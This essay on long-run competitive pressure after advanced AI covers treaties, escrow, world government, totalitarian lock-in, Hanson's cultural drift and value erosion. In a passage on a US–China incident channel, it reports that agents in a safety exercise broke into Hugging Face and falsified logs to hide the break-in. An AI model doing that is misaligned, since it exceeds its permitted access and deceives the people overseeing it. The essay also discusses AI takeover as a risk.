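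Companies avoid this problem by signing contracts that courts enforce, but no court can reliably compel a powerful state. One substitute is escrow, in which a neutral party holds money that a country loses if it breaks its promise. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed this for climate treaties in 2012, and Assadi thinks it could work for peace treaties too. In the example, A could gain up to 25 units by breaking the deal, so a deposit of more than 25 would remove the temptation. If the neutral party could prove only half of all violations, the deposit would have to exceed 50.

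The joint tribunal that the United States and Iran set up after the Iranian revolution is a partial precedent for escrow between countries. Frozen Iranian assets were set aside to pay claims, and Assadi recalls that the tribunal resolved more than 90% of the claims. But escrow works only when the deposit is worth more than what a country could gain by breaking its promise, and when that country can't seize the deposit. A country that expected to control the world by breaking its promise would not care much about losing a deposit.

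Bostrom and Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce a deal automatically. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not sabotaged the design, which is hard. The Underhanded C Contest challenged programmers to write harmless-looking software that secretly misbehaved. In 2015 the task was to write a program that inspectors could use to check whether an object was a nuclear weapon. The winning entry changed how much of the data the program analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a weapon. A country using that program could have dismantled fakes in front of inspectors and kept its real weapons.

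Programmers can prove mathematically that some software meets its specification, which would rule out many such tricks. But the two sides might still misunderstand what the specification implies.

Some writers expect advanced AIs to cooperate almost perfectly because they could read one another's code and rewrite their own to make promises binding. Assadi doubts we can be confident of this. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may be no better at reading or editing themselves than people are at doing the same to their own brains. But they might redesign themselves to be more transparent if this made them more attractive partners.

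*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more optimistic about binding promises, arguing that advanced AI might allow commitments that last indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret them. A country could also commit irrevocably to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction. That could keep the peace, but a country could use the same technology to commit to attacking anyone who refused its demands. In the example, if A bound itself to accept no less than 70 units and B bound itself to accept no less than 50, they would be certain to fight. Binding promises therefore help only if the parties negotiate before making them.

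### Would rivals come to want the same things?

Agreements would also be easier to reach if there were less to disagree about. Assadi draws on work by Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, to argue that wealth could make people less willing to fight. Suppose a person's wellbeing rises by one unit whenever their income doubles, and death is as bad for them as living on $500 a year. They can attack someone equally rich, with a 60% chance of doubling their income and a 40% chance of dying.

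At $1,000 a year, they gain one unit if they win and lose one if they die. The attack is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 units, so it seems worthwhile. At $64,000 a year, they still gain only one unit if they win but lose seven if they die, so the attack is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 7 = −2.2 units.

This result depends on human psychology. An agent that valued every extra dollar equally, and valued its own death at zero, would accept the gamble however rich it was. Digital minds might be like this if competition had shaped them to want as much as possible. Human leaders also rarely face a 40% chance of dying in the wars they start.

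People's moral and political aims might converge too. Many disputes over policy are partly about facts, such as how a tax affects employment, and better evidence could settle them. If there are objective moral truths, future people might discover them as they discover physical laws. Even if there aren't, people might reach the same conclusions after enough reflection. Assadi is sceptical of both moral arguments. He sees no obvious reason to think that there is only one correct way to reflect, or that everyone who followed it would reach the same answer.

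Full agreement may not be necessary. The podcast's host imagines aliens who want only a chemical that people have no use for. They would have little reason to fight us, because both sides could have what they wanted. Assadi agrees but adds that conflicts become more likely when everyone has preferences about something they share, such as the Earth's climate.

### Defences that let a group ignore its rivals

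Rivals who couldn't affect one another wouldn't need to coordinate. For a long time, the farmers who displaced foragers elsewhere could not reach some remote islands. Assadi suggests that this is partly why people on the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, kept foraging. Isolation protected them as well as a strong army would have, and they didn't have to maintain one.

A strong defensive advantage would similarly protect everyone from competitive pressure. If five countries could not successfully attack one another, one of them could ban exhausting work or digital minds bred for obedience and still survive, even if the other four grew faster.

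The required advantage could become very large, though. If the country with the ban grew by 1% a year and a rival grew by 3%, the rival would be about 50 times as rich after 200 years. The slower country would then need defences that worked against an opponent with 50 times its resources, and the ratio would keep growing until the rival reached some limit.

A threat of total destruction might be enough. Assadi gives the extreme example of a world where every country has a bomb that could destroy everything, so nobody dares to invade anyone. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, pointed out to him that calling such a weapon defensive is odd. Deterrence also requires knowing whom to punish. The writer Gwern has argued that victims of an attack in space might not be able to tell where it came from, which would favour whoever struck first.

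Strong defences protect only what a group already has, so the most determined settlers might still claim most of the stars first. They also do nothing to limit competition within each group. The expansion of the universe will eventually cut clusters of galaxies off from one another, but rival settlers within a cluster would still have to deal with one another.

### A lower bound on the risk

Assadi combines the three conditions into a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. If such a future is inevitable when none of them exists, its probability must be at least

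P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He gives no numbers of his own. The table shows two examples, one for someone who doubts that the conditions will arise and one for someone fairly optimistic.

| | Doubtful | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| No world government | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| No strong coordination, given that | 0.7 | 0.4 |
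| No strong defensive advantage, given both | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Minimum chance of an evolutionary future | about 25% | about 5% |
| The same, if there is a 20% chance that extinction or AI takeover comes first | about 20% | about 4% |

The word "given" matters because the conditions are related. If governments never merge because they distrust one another, they will probably find it harder to make strong treaties. Someone who thought about each condition separately might therefore underestimate the risk.

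The last row follows a note in which Assadi allows that people might die out or lose control to AI before competition has its full effect. We account for this by multiplying the result by one minus the probability that either happens first.

Assadi wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the problem. To bring the minimum below 1%, someone equally confident about each condition would have to be more than 78% sure that it will arise if the earlier ones don't. Being 99% sure of a world government would also be enough.

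### How reliable is the bound?

The bound relies on the claim that an evolutionary future is inevitable if none of the three conditions holds, which Assadi says in the interview that he believes. But competition might produce something close to what people would have chosen, as Millidge hopes. It might also have too few rounds to change much, as when settlers send probes directly to distant galaxies. Or countries might reach a few limited agreements on the practices that matter most without ever achieving strong coordination.

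Whether an evolutionary future is inevitable depends partly on how we define it. If it means a future that almost nobody would have chosen, it is not inevitable, because a lucky result wouldn't count as one. If it means a future that nobody had the power to choose, the claim that it is inevitable is much easier to defend, but the bound then tells us less about whether the future will be bad.

The bound could also be too low, because a world government, a treaty or strong defences would only make it possible for humanity to choose its future. A world government might never restrict the competition that mattered. Isolated groups might use their safety to copy themselves. Any of these protections might collapse after a few centuries.

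Suppose competition has a 30% chance of leading somewhere acceptable when none of the conditions exists. Suppose also that when one does exist, there is a 20% chance that people waste it or lose it. Ignoring extinction and AI takeover, the doubtful person's risk becomes

0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.2

or about 33%. The optimist's risk becomes 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.2, or about 22%. More than four-fifths of the optimist's risk now comes from cases where people had a chance to choose and failed to take it or keep it. Someone who expects a world government or strong treaties should therefore worry mostly about how people will use them and how long they will last.

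### Could AI make a choice last?

An institution with a constant risk of collapse will eventually fail, but one whose risk keeps shrinking might not. For example, an institution with a 20% risk of collapse in its first century, halving each century after that, would have about a 65% chance of lasting for ever.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could reduce the risk in this way. They conclude that an institution run by AGI could probably pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. To do so, it would have to preserve an accurate record of the goals, keep interpreting them as intended, and defend itself.

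Keeping a record of the institution's goals is the easiest part. Suppose it stores five copies in different places, and each has an independent 1% chance of damage every year. Once a year, the institution compares them and restores any damaged copy to match the majority. The chance that most copies are damaged in the same year is about one in 100,000. With 11 copies, it is less than one in two billion. An enemy or a design flaw could still damage all the copies at once.

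Interpretation is harder, because situations keep arising that the founders never considered. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* compares an AGI-enforced constitution to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle any question about the American one. An AGI that understood the founders' views could play the ghosts' role. The AGI would also need loyal staff. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a regime that saves a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and regularly replaces its workers with fresh copies.

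One of Assadi's three conditions would still have to hold. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military powers would agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. AGI could make that agreement last, but the powers would have to reach it first. Even if the institution preserved its goals perfectly, a rival that stayed outside and grew faster might still overwhelm it.

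The timing of the decision matters too. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that people's values are incomplete at any given moment, so an AGI might keep enforcing goals that its makers would have come to see as mistaken. If governments in 1700 had been able to fix their laws permanently, few would have banned slavery.

Waiting is also risky, because institutions could lose their ability to plan ahead. In the scenario the paper describes, constant crises interrupt long-term work, and the economists who can forecast large risks leave. Within decades, nobody knows how to do the work. Rebuilding this expertise would mean taking money from the response to the next crisis, so a government might never do it. People could then have the power to choose their future but know too little to choose well.

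### How far have the United States and China come?

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue between the two leading AI powers on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese account, *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Global Times, 2026), also mentions the dialogue and the channel.

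An AI incident channel between the United States and China is among the easiest agreements to keep, because both countries benefit if neither mistakes an accident for an attack. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, during a safety exercise nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. If such agents entered a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation.

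Even this requires some preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Triolo expects the channel to last only if it protects sensitive information, the same difficulty Fearon found in bargaining over war. An attacker would also be tempted to describe a deliberate attack as an accident.

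The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the dialogue to go a little further. He said in a speech, reported in November by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), that the countries would exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests could make a future agreement on AI development easier to verify, but neither government has agreed to slow down. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support at present. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a narrow lead likewise has little room for caution.

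Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent abroad.

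Keeping this promise could mean giving up a military advantage, since a military that waits for human approval may react more slowly than one that doesn't. The promise also has none of the supports that Assadi describes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it, and that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or what would count as a major operation, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

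Verification would be difficult even if both governments wanted it. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a person or a program chose a target. Kitsch Liao, a China analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. An inspector might be able to confirm that an officer approved every strike, but not that the officer took the time to consider refusing.

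## What would it cost to restrain competition?

Treaties between rivals are hard to verify and usually leave somebody out. Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a single authority that would cover everyone and could change what competition rewards. Alexander wanted a superintelligent machine to be that authority, but Bostrom's singleton could equally be a democratic world government.

A fitness function describes how an organism's traits affect the number of successors it leaves. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom suggests that a singleton could deliberately reshape this function to avoid the worst evolutionary futures. Suppose half of all ems spend some of their time on friendship and music, while the other half only work. The first group grows by 3% a year and the second by 5%. After 200 years, the first group's share of the population would fall from 50% to about 2%. A government could prevent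 this by taxing the full-time workers enough to slow their growth by one percentage point and giving the money to the others. If a given sum supported the same number of new ems in both groups, both would grow by 4% and each would remain half of the population.

Bostrom doubts that agents with worthwhile lives could protect themselves without a singleton. If the music-loving ems subsidised one another, the money would only move around within a group that was still growing by 3%. If they refused to deal with the full-time workers, they would lose the benefits of trade as well. They could tax the workers in their own territory, but some could leave for a place without the tax. Even if those who left owned only 1% of the world's wealth, they would own more than half of it after about 240 years, assuming each group's wealth grew as fast as its population.

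Bostrom also says that a singleton could prevent the race through space that Hanson describes. He adds that if countries created one before any of them gained a decisive technology, it could share the benefits more evenly than one that the winner imposed. But a singleton that rewards worthwhile lives would have to decide which lives those are, and people who disagreed could not escape its rule.

### A tyranny with no outside world

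Caplan considers a world government one of the most dangerous things people could build. In *What the Future Holds*, he asks whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were inherently short-lived or just happened to end early. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's death. Caplan concludes that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it can find successors who still believe in it.

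Competing with freer countries makes it harder for a regime to find successors who believe in its system. To keep up, it has to let some of its future leaders learn from those countries, and those leaders may then lose faith in the system. A world government would not face this problem. In a passage that Assadi quotes, Caplan adds that such a government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even help it, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime.

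Small differences in the risk at each succession have a large effect over time. A regime with a one-in-three chance of softening at every change of leader would have less than a 2% chance of getting through ten changes without softening. If the risk were only 2% each time, its chance of getting through all ten would be 82%. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that AI could remove this risk altogether, because AI systems that enforced a regime's rules would not die.

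Ilya Somin, a legal scholar writing for the Cato Institute, writes that the West's example helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe, and that the new democracies in Spain and Portugal probably encouraged democracy in Latin America. But North Korea's rulers have passed power from father to son twice, despite sharing a border with a much richer democracy. A regime willing to be poor can apparently survive comparison with a richer neighbor for a long time, so removing the comparison may matter less than Caplan thinks.

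In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the book chapter that Assadi quotes, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He would raise this to 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1% if the number did not fall. He admits that these are guesses, but they show how much of the danger he attributes to political unification.

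### Would a world government decay?

A world government that avoided tyranny might still govern worse over time. Hanson calls this rot, and in *Will World Government Rot?* (2021) he looks for it in other complicated systems. As programmers add features to a large program, its parts become more interconnected, until any change risks breaking something else and starting again is easier. Legal codes also grow tangled, though a ruler can occasionally simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and industries with very few firms innovate less.

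Hanson cites nuclear power as an example of an industry under strict, globally coordinated regulation, where costs have risen enormously. Assadi took the same restrictions as a sign that countries can give up a competitive advantage when they want to. Both could be right, since countries may have chosen the restrictions freely and still been wrong to adopt them.

Competition limits the damage when a firm or program decays, though it doesn't stop the decay. Suppose an organisation becomes 0.5% less effective each year, and its customers leave for a new rival once the organisation is 20% less effective than when it started. They will leave after about 45 years. If they have no alternative, the organisation will still be in charge after 200 years, at 37% of its original effectiveness.

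Hanson later added a study of states to his evidence. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues applied methods from research on human ageing to 324 pre-modern states spanning five thousand years (sample described in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*). They found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, so a few states lasted for millennia.

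This only partly supports Hanson. The rising risk suggests that states weaken with age, but we would expect the risk to keep rising if decay continued indefinitely. Most of these states had neighbours that could attack or replace them, so the study can't show how a state without rivals would age.

Decay and tyranny might also work against each other. A world government that decayed badly enough would collapse, which would free its subjects but also bring back competition. The worst case is a government that decays but survives because nobody outside it can exploit its weakness. Hanson wonders whether a very simple system of largely independent parts would avoid this. If so, a world government that enforced a few rules might be safer than one that managed everything.

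Better government would not necessarily solve the problem. Hanson invented futarchy, a system in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries that a world futarchy that aimed to preserve itself for as long as possible and keep its residents happy in the meantime might block every rival while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction.

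### Cultural drift

Hanson believes weak competition is already doing harm. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that humanity owes its success to people copying one another's behaviour while selection removed the habits that failed. Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that were reluctant to change. War, famine and disease often destroyed the ones that adopted harmful customs, and their neighbours took over the land.

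He thinks each part of this process has since weakened. Peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and the world's elites now share a single culture. Activists change its norms quickly, for reasons that have little to do with survival. Because of peace and wealth, "cultures hardly ever die anymore". Meanwhile, the conditions a culture must adapt to are changing much faster, since the world economy doubles in less than 20 years.

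Variety among cultures would matter because selection between them could outweigh harmful changes in norms. Suppose random changes in norms lower a culture's chances of survival by an average of 1 point per generation, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If thousands of cultures started out equally successful, and the better half replaced the worse half after one generation, the average would rise by about 3 points. A single world culture would lose a point on average because it would have no better culture to copy.

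Hanson accepts that selection still works well on technology and business methods, which individuals and firms can change by themselves. He worries about norms that people can't easily change alone, such as when to marry and how to raise children. His main evidence is low fertility, but he also mentions rising mental illness and drug addiction, tangled laws, and excessive spending on schools and medicine.

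Low fertility is a good example, because a culture that doesn't replace its members will shrink unless it attracts others. The rest of the list is much weaker, because Hanson doesn't show that these problems result from a lack of selection. Rich societies might spend more on medicine simply because they can afford it. He also expects population decline to almost stop innovation, after which fast-growing religious groups such as the Amish would come to dominate the world.

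*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by a writer who interviewed Hanson, calls Hanson's forecast about innovation the weakest part of his argument. The economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson relies on, wrote that his own results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think universities and laboratories have made progress less dependent on population. Boyd would worry more if there were only 100,000 people left. Hanson replies that Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics.

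AI is another reason to doubt the forecast. Hanson agrees that machines could replace the missing inventors but doubts that cheap human-level AI will arrive in the 50 to 100 years before innovation runs short. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* considers this quite pessimistic given recent progress. But AI could keep the economy growing without making its owners' norms any more useful for survival.

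*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a different objection, that if the Amish replaced modern liberal societies, selection would be working as it should. The loss would matter only to people who value what would disappear with those societies. Hanson replied that this is his point, and that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its fall. He added that the collapse of a worldwide culture would do widespread damage. His argument is therefore partly about values, though he presents it as a view of culture from outside.

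The possible cures for weak competition have serious drawbacks. Hanson suggests that splitting the world into many isolated cultures would restore variety but greatly reduce innovation. Bringing back poverty, war and disease would restore selection but would obviously do terrible harm. He writes in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that he can't think of a more promising solution than futarchy, as long as it has the right goals. But futarchy would make government stronger, which could weaken competition further.

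### Value erosion and Assadi's two cautions

Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, coined the term value erosion for the permanent loss of much of the future's value through competitive pressure. It would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which covers both extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. The resulting world need not be bad overall. If the best achievable future were worth 1,000 units and competition led to one worth 50, 95% of the achievable value would be lost, even if everyone in that future were content.

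Assadi takes value erosion seriously because being good and being good at competing are different properties. They may often go together, since evolution has produced much that people value. But a perfect match would be strange, and when the best futures are many times better than merely good ones, even a moderate mismatch could lose a great deal of value.

He nevertheless warns that people may be unable to prevent value erosion. He measures the problem's tractability by how much lower the risk would be if people made an effort to prevent it. Those who worry most about value erosion tend to believe that competition matters more than leaders' decisions, and if they are right, their own decisions probably won't matter much either.

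This weakens the case for acting but does not remove it, because few people are certain which view of history is correct. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that competition decides everything, in which case the risk of value erosion is 60% whatever anyone does. Otherwise, an effort to restrain competition would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. Overall, the effort lowers the risk from 40% to 35%. The person's doubts halve the expected benefit from ten percentage points to five, but a reduction of that size could still be worth a great deal.

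Assadi also warns that preventing value erosion could raise other risks, especially global tyranny. We can estimate the trade-off by combining Caplan's guesses with the earlier examples of a doubtful person and an optimist. Without a world government, the doubtful person saw a 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, chance of having neither strong coordination nor a strong defensive advantage. A perfectly effective world government would remove this risk of an evolutionary future. But Caplan guesses that going from many countries to one would raise the risk of a thousand-year tyranny by about 25 percentage points. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the doubtful person should favour the world government, while the optimist, whose figure was 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, should oppose it.

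The outcomes may not be equally bad, though. A tyranny that ended after a thousand years would do far less harm than a permanent loss, but a permanent tyranny that made people suffer could be much worse than value erosion. Assadi thinks agreements among separate powers may be more promising than a world government, since they would leave some rivals in place.

### Narrower restraints

People could also restrain only the kinds of competition they fear most. The four measures below would leave most other competition alone.

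| Measure | What it would prevent | Who would have to enforce it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property rights in space | Waste in races to arrive first | Whoever controls launches, then neighbouring settlers | Settlers leave before there is an agreement, or ignore borders once they are far away |
| Limits on copying minds | Subsistence wages and rapid selection among workers | Every country with enough computers to run many minds | A large country refuses, or criminals hide copies |
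| A ban on locust-like values | Rivals that burn whatever they reach | Everyone whom a new group of locusts could outrun | Locusts hide their aims, or rulers call their opponents locusts |
| Treaties on particular races | One harmful practice at a time | The members of each treaty | Outsiders gain too much, or new races start faster than countries can agree |

Current law does little to prevent a race for resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory there but doesn't allocate the resources in it. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own whatever they extract. Under these rules nobody can own an asteroid, but an American company that reaches one first can keep what it mines. Hanson's model makes a similar assumption about unsettled oases.

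If everyone divided the reachable galaxies before launching any probes and respected the borders, nobody would gain by arriving early. Police could not catch up with a fast probe that broke the agreement, so inspectors would have to check before launch that every probe was built to comply. These inspections would matter more if galaxies were easy to defend, because a settler who took somebody else's empty galaxy could then keep it.

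Limits on copying digital minds would do more for people on Earth, since they could protect wages and slow down selection among those minds. But to enforce them, officials would need to know what is running on computers almost everywhere. 80,000 Hours warns that totalitarian rulers could take over the monitoring systems that countries build to control dangerous technologies. A tax on copies would need less intrusive inspection than a ban.

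A ban on locust-like values is in one respect the narrowest of the four measures, because all other groups could go on competing. It is also the only one that restricts what agents want rather than what they do. Treaties alone would not be enough, because locusts would gain nothing by signing them.

Finding the locusts could be very difficult. Suppose a million groups want to send out settlers and 100 of them are locusts. A test that catches 99% of locusts and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would catch 99 locusts and flag about 10,000 innocent groups. The one locust it missed might be enough to start the race. A government that wanted to get rid of its opponents could also hide them among the innocent groups flagged by mistake.

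Banning the conduct that makes locusts dangerous would be easier. Neighbours could see a settler using up whole stars for fuel and could punish it without having to know its motives. However, locusts that planned ahead could behave well until they were strong enough to ignore the punishment, just as Shulman's Eudaimonians could put off building their happy worlds.

Treaties that restrain one particular race have the best record, since the agreement on CFCs worked without a world government. They also leave countries free to experiment in other areas. But people disagree about which races are harmful. Somin, for example, thinks the 15% global minimum corporate tax would suppress valuable competition.

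Treaties also have to keep up with new technology. If a dangerous race began every 20 years and countries had an 80% chance of stopping each one, they would have only about a one-in-70,000 chance of stopping all 50 over a thousand years. Failures would be acceptable if people could recover from them, as they did when illegal CFC production resumed, but a single failure that let locusts escape into space would be disastrous. A sensible policy might therefore put the strictest controls on the few races that nobody could reverse.

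### How much competition should remain?

Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some restraint, at least on locusts, but he recognises that giving anyone the power to impose it is dangerous. If defence is easy and locusts gain little by burning resources, a few rules might be enough. If attack is easy, peaceful groups would need to find locusts early and stop them everywhere, which would take something much closer to a world government.

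Hanson would accept much more competition. Writing about cultural drift, he argues that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants their values to last must attach them to a way of life that can survive. He would let markets take over more of what custom and governments now control, including parts of education and child-rearing. He would also lift the legal limits on funds that reinvest nearly all their gains.

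Values that accompany a successful way of life may still be a burden to it. If one society prizes open inquiry and a rival does equally well without it, selection will not favor open inquiry. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* argues that truth-seeking is probably useful enough to survive, and that institutions like monasteries could protect it through a decline. This argument is more plausible for truth-seeking than for leisure or kindness to the weak.

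The choice between Carlsmith's position and Hanson's depends heavily on how good a competitive future would be. Suppose a well-restrained future is worth 80 units and a tyranny is worth nothing. If free competition would produce a future worth 30, restraint has the higher expected value as long as its chance of ending in tyranny is below 62.5%. If free competition would produce a future worth 70, as someone who shares Hanson's view of em life might believe, that limit falls to 12.5%. If tyranny would involve enough suffering to be worth −100, the two limits fall to about 28% and 6%.
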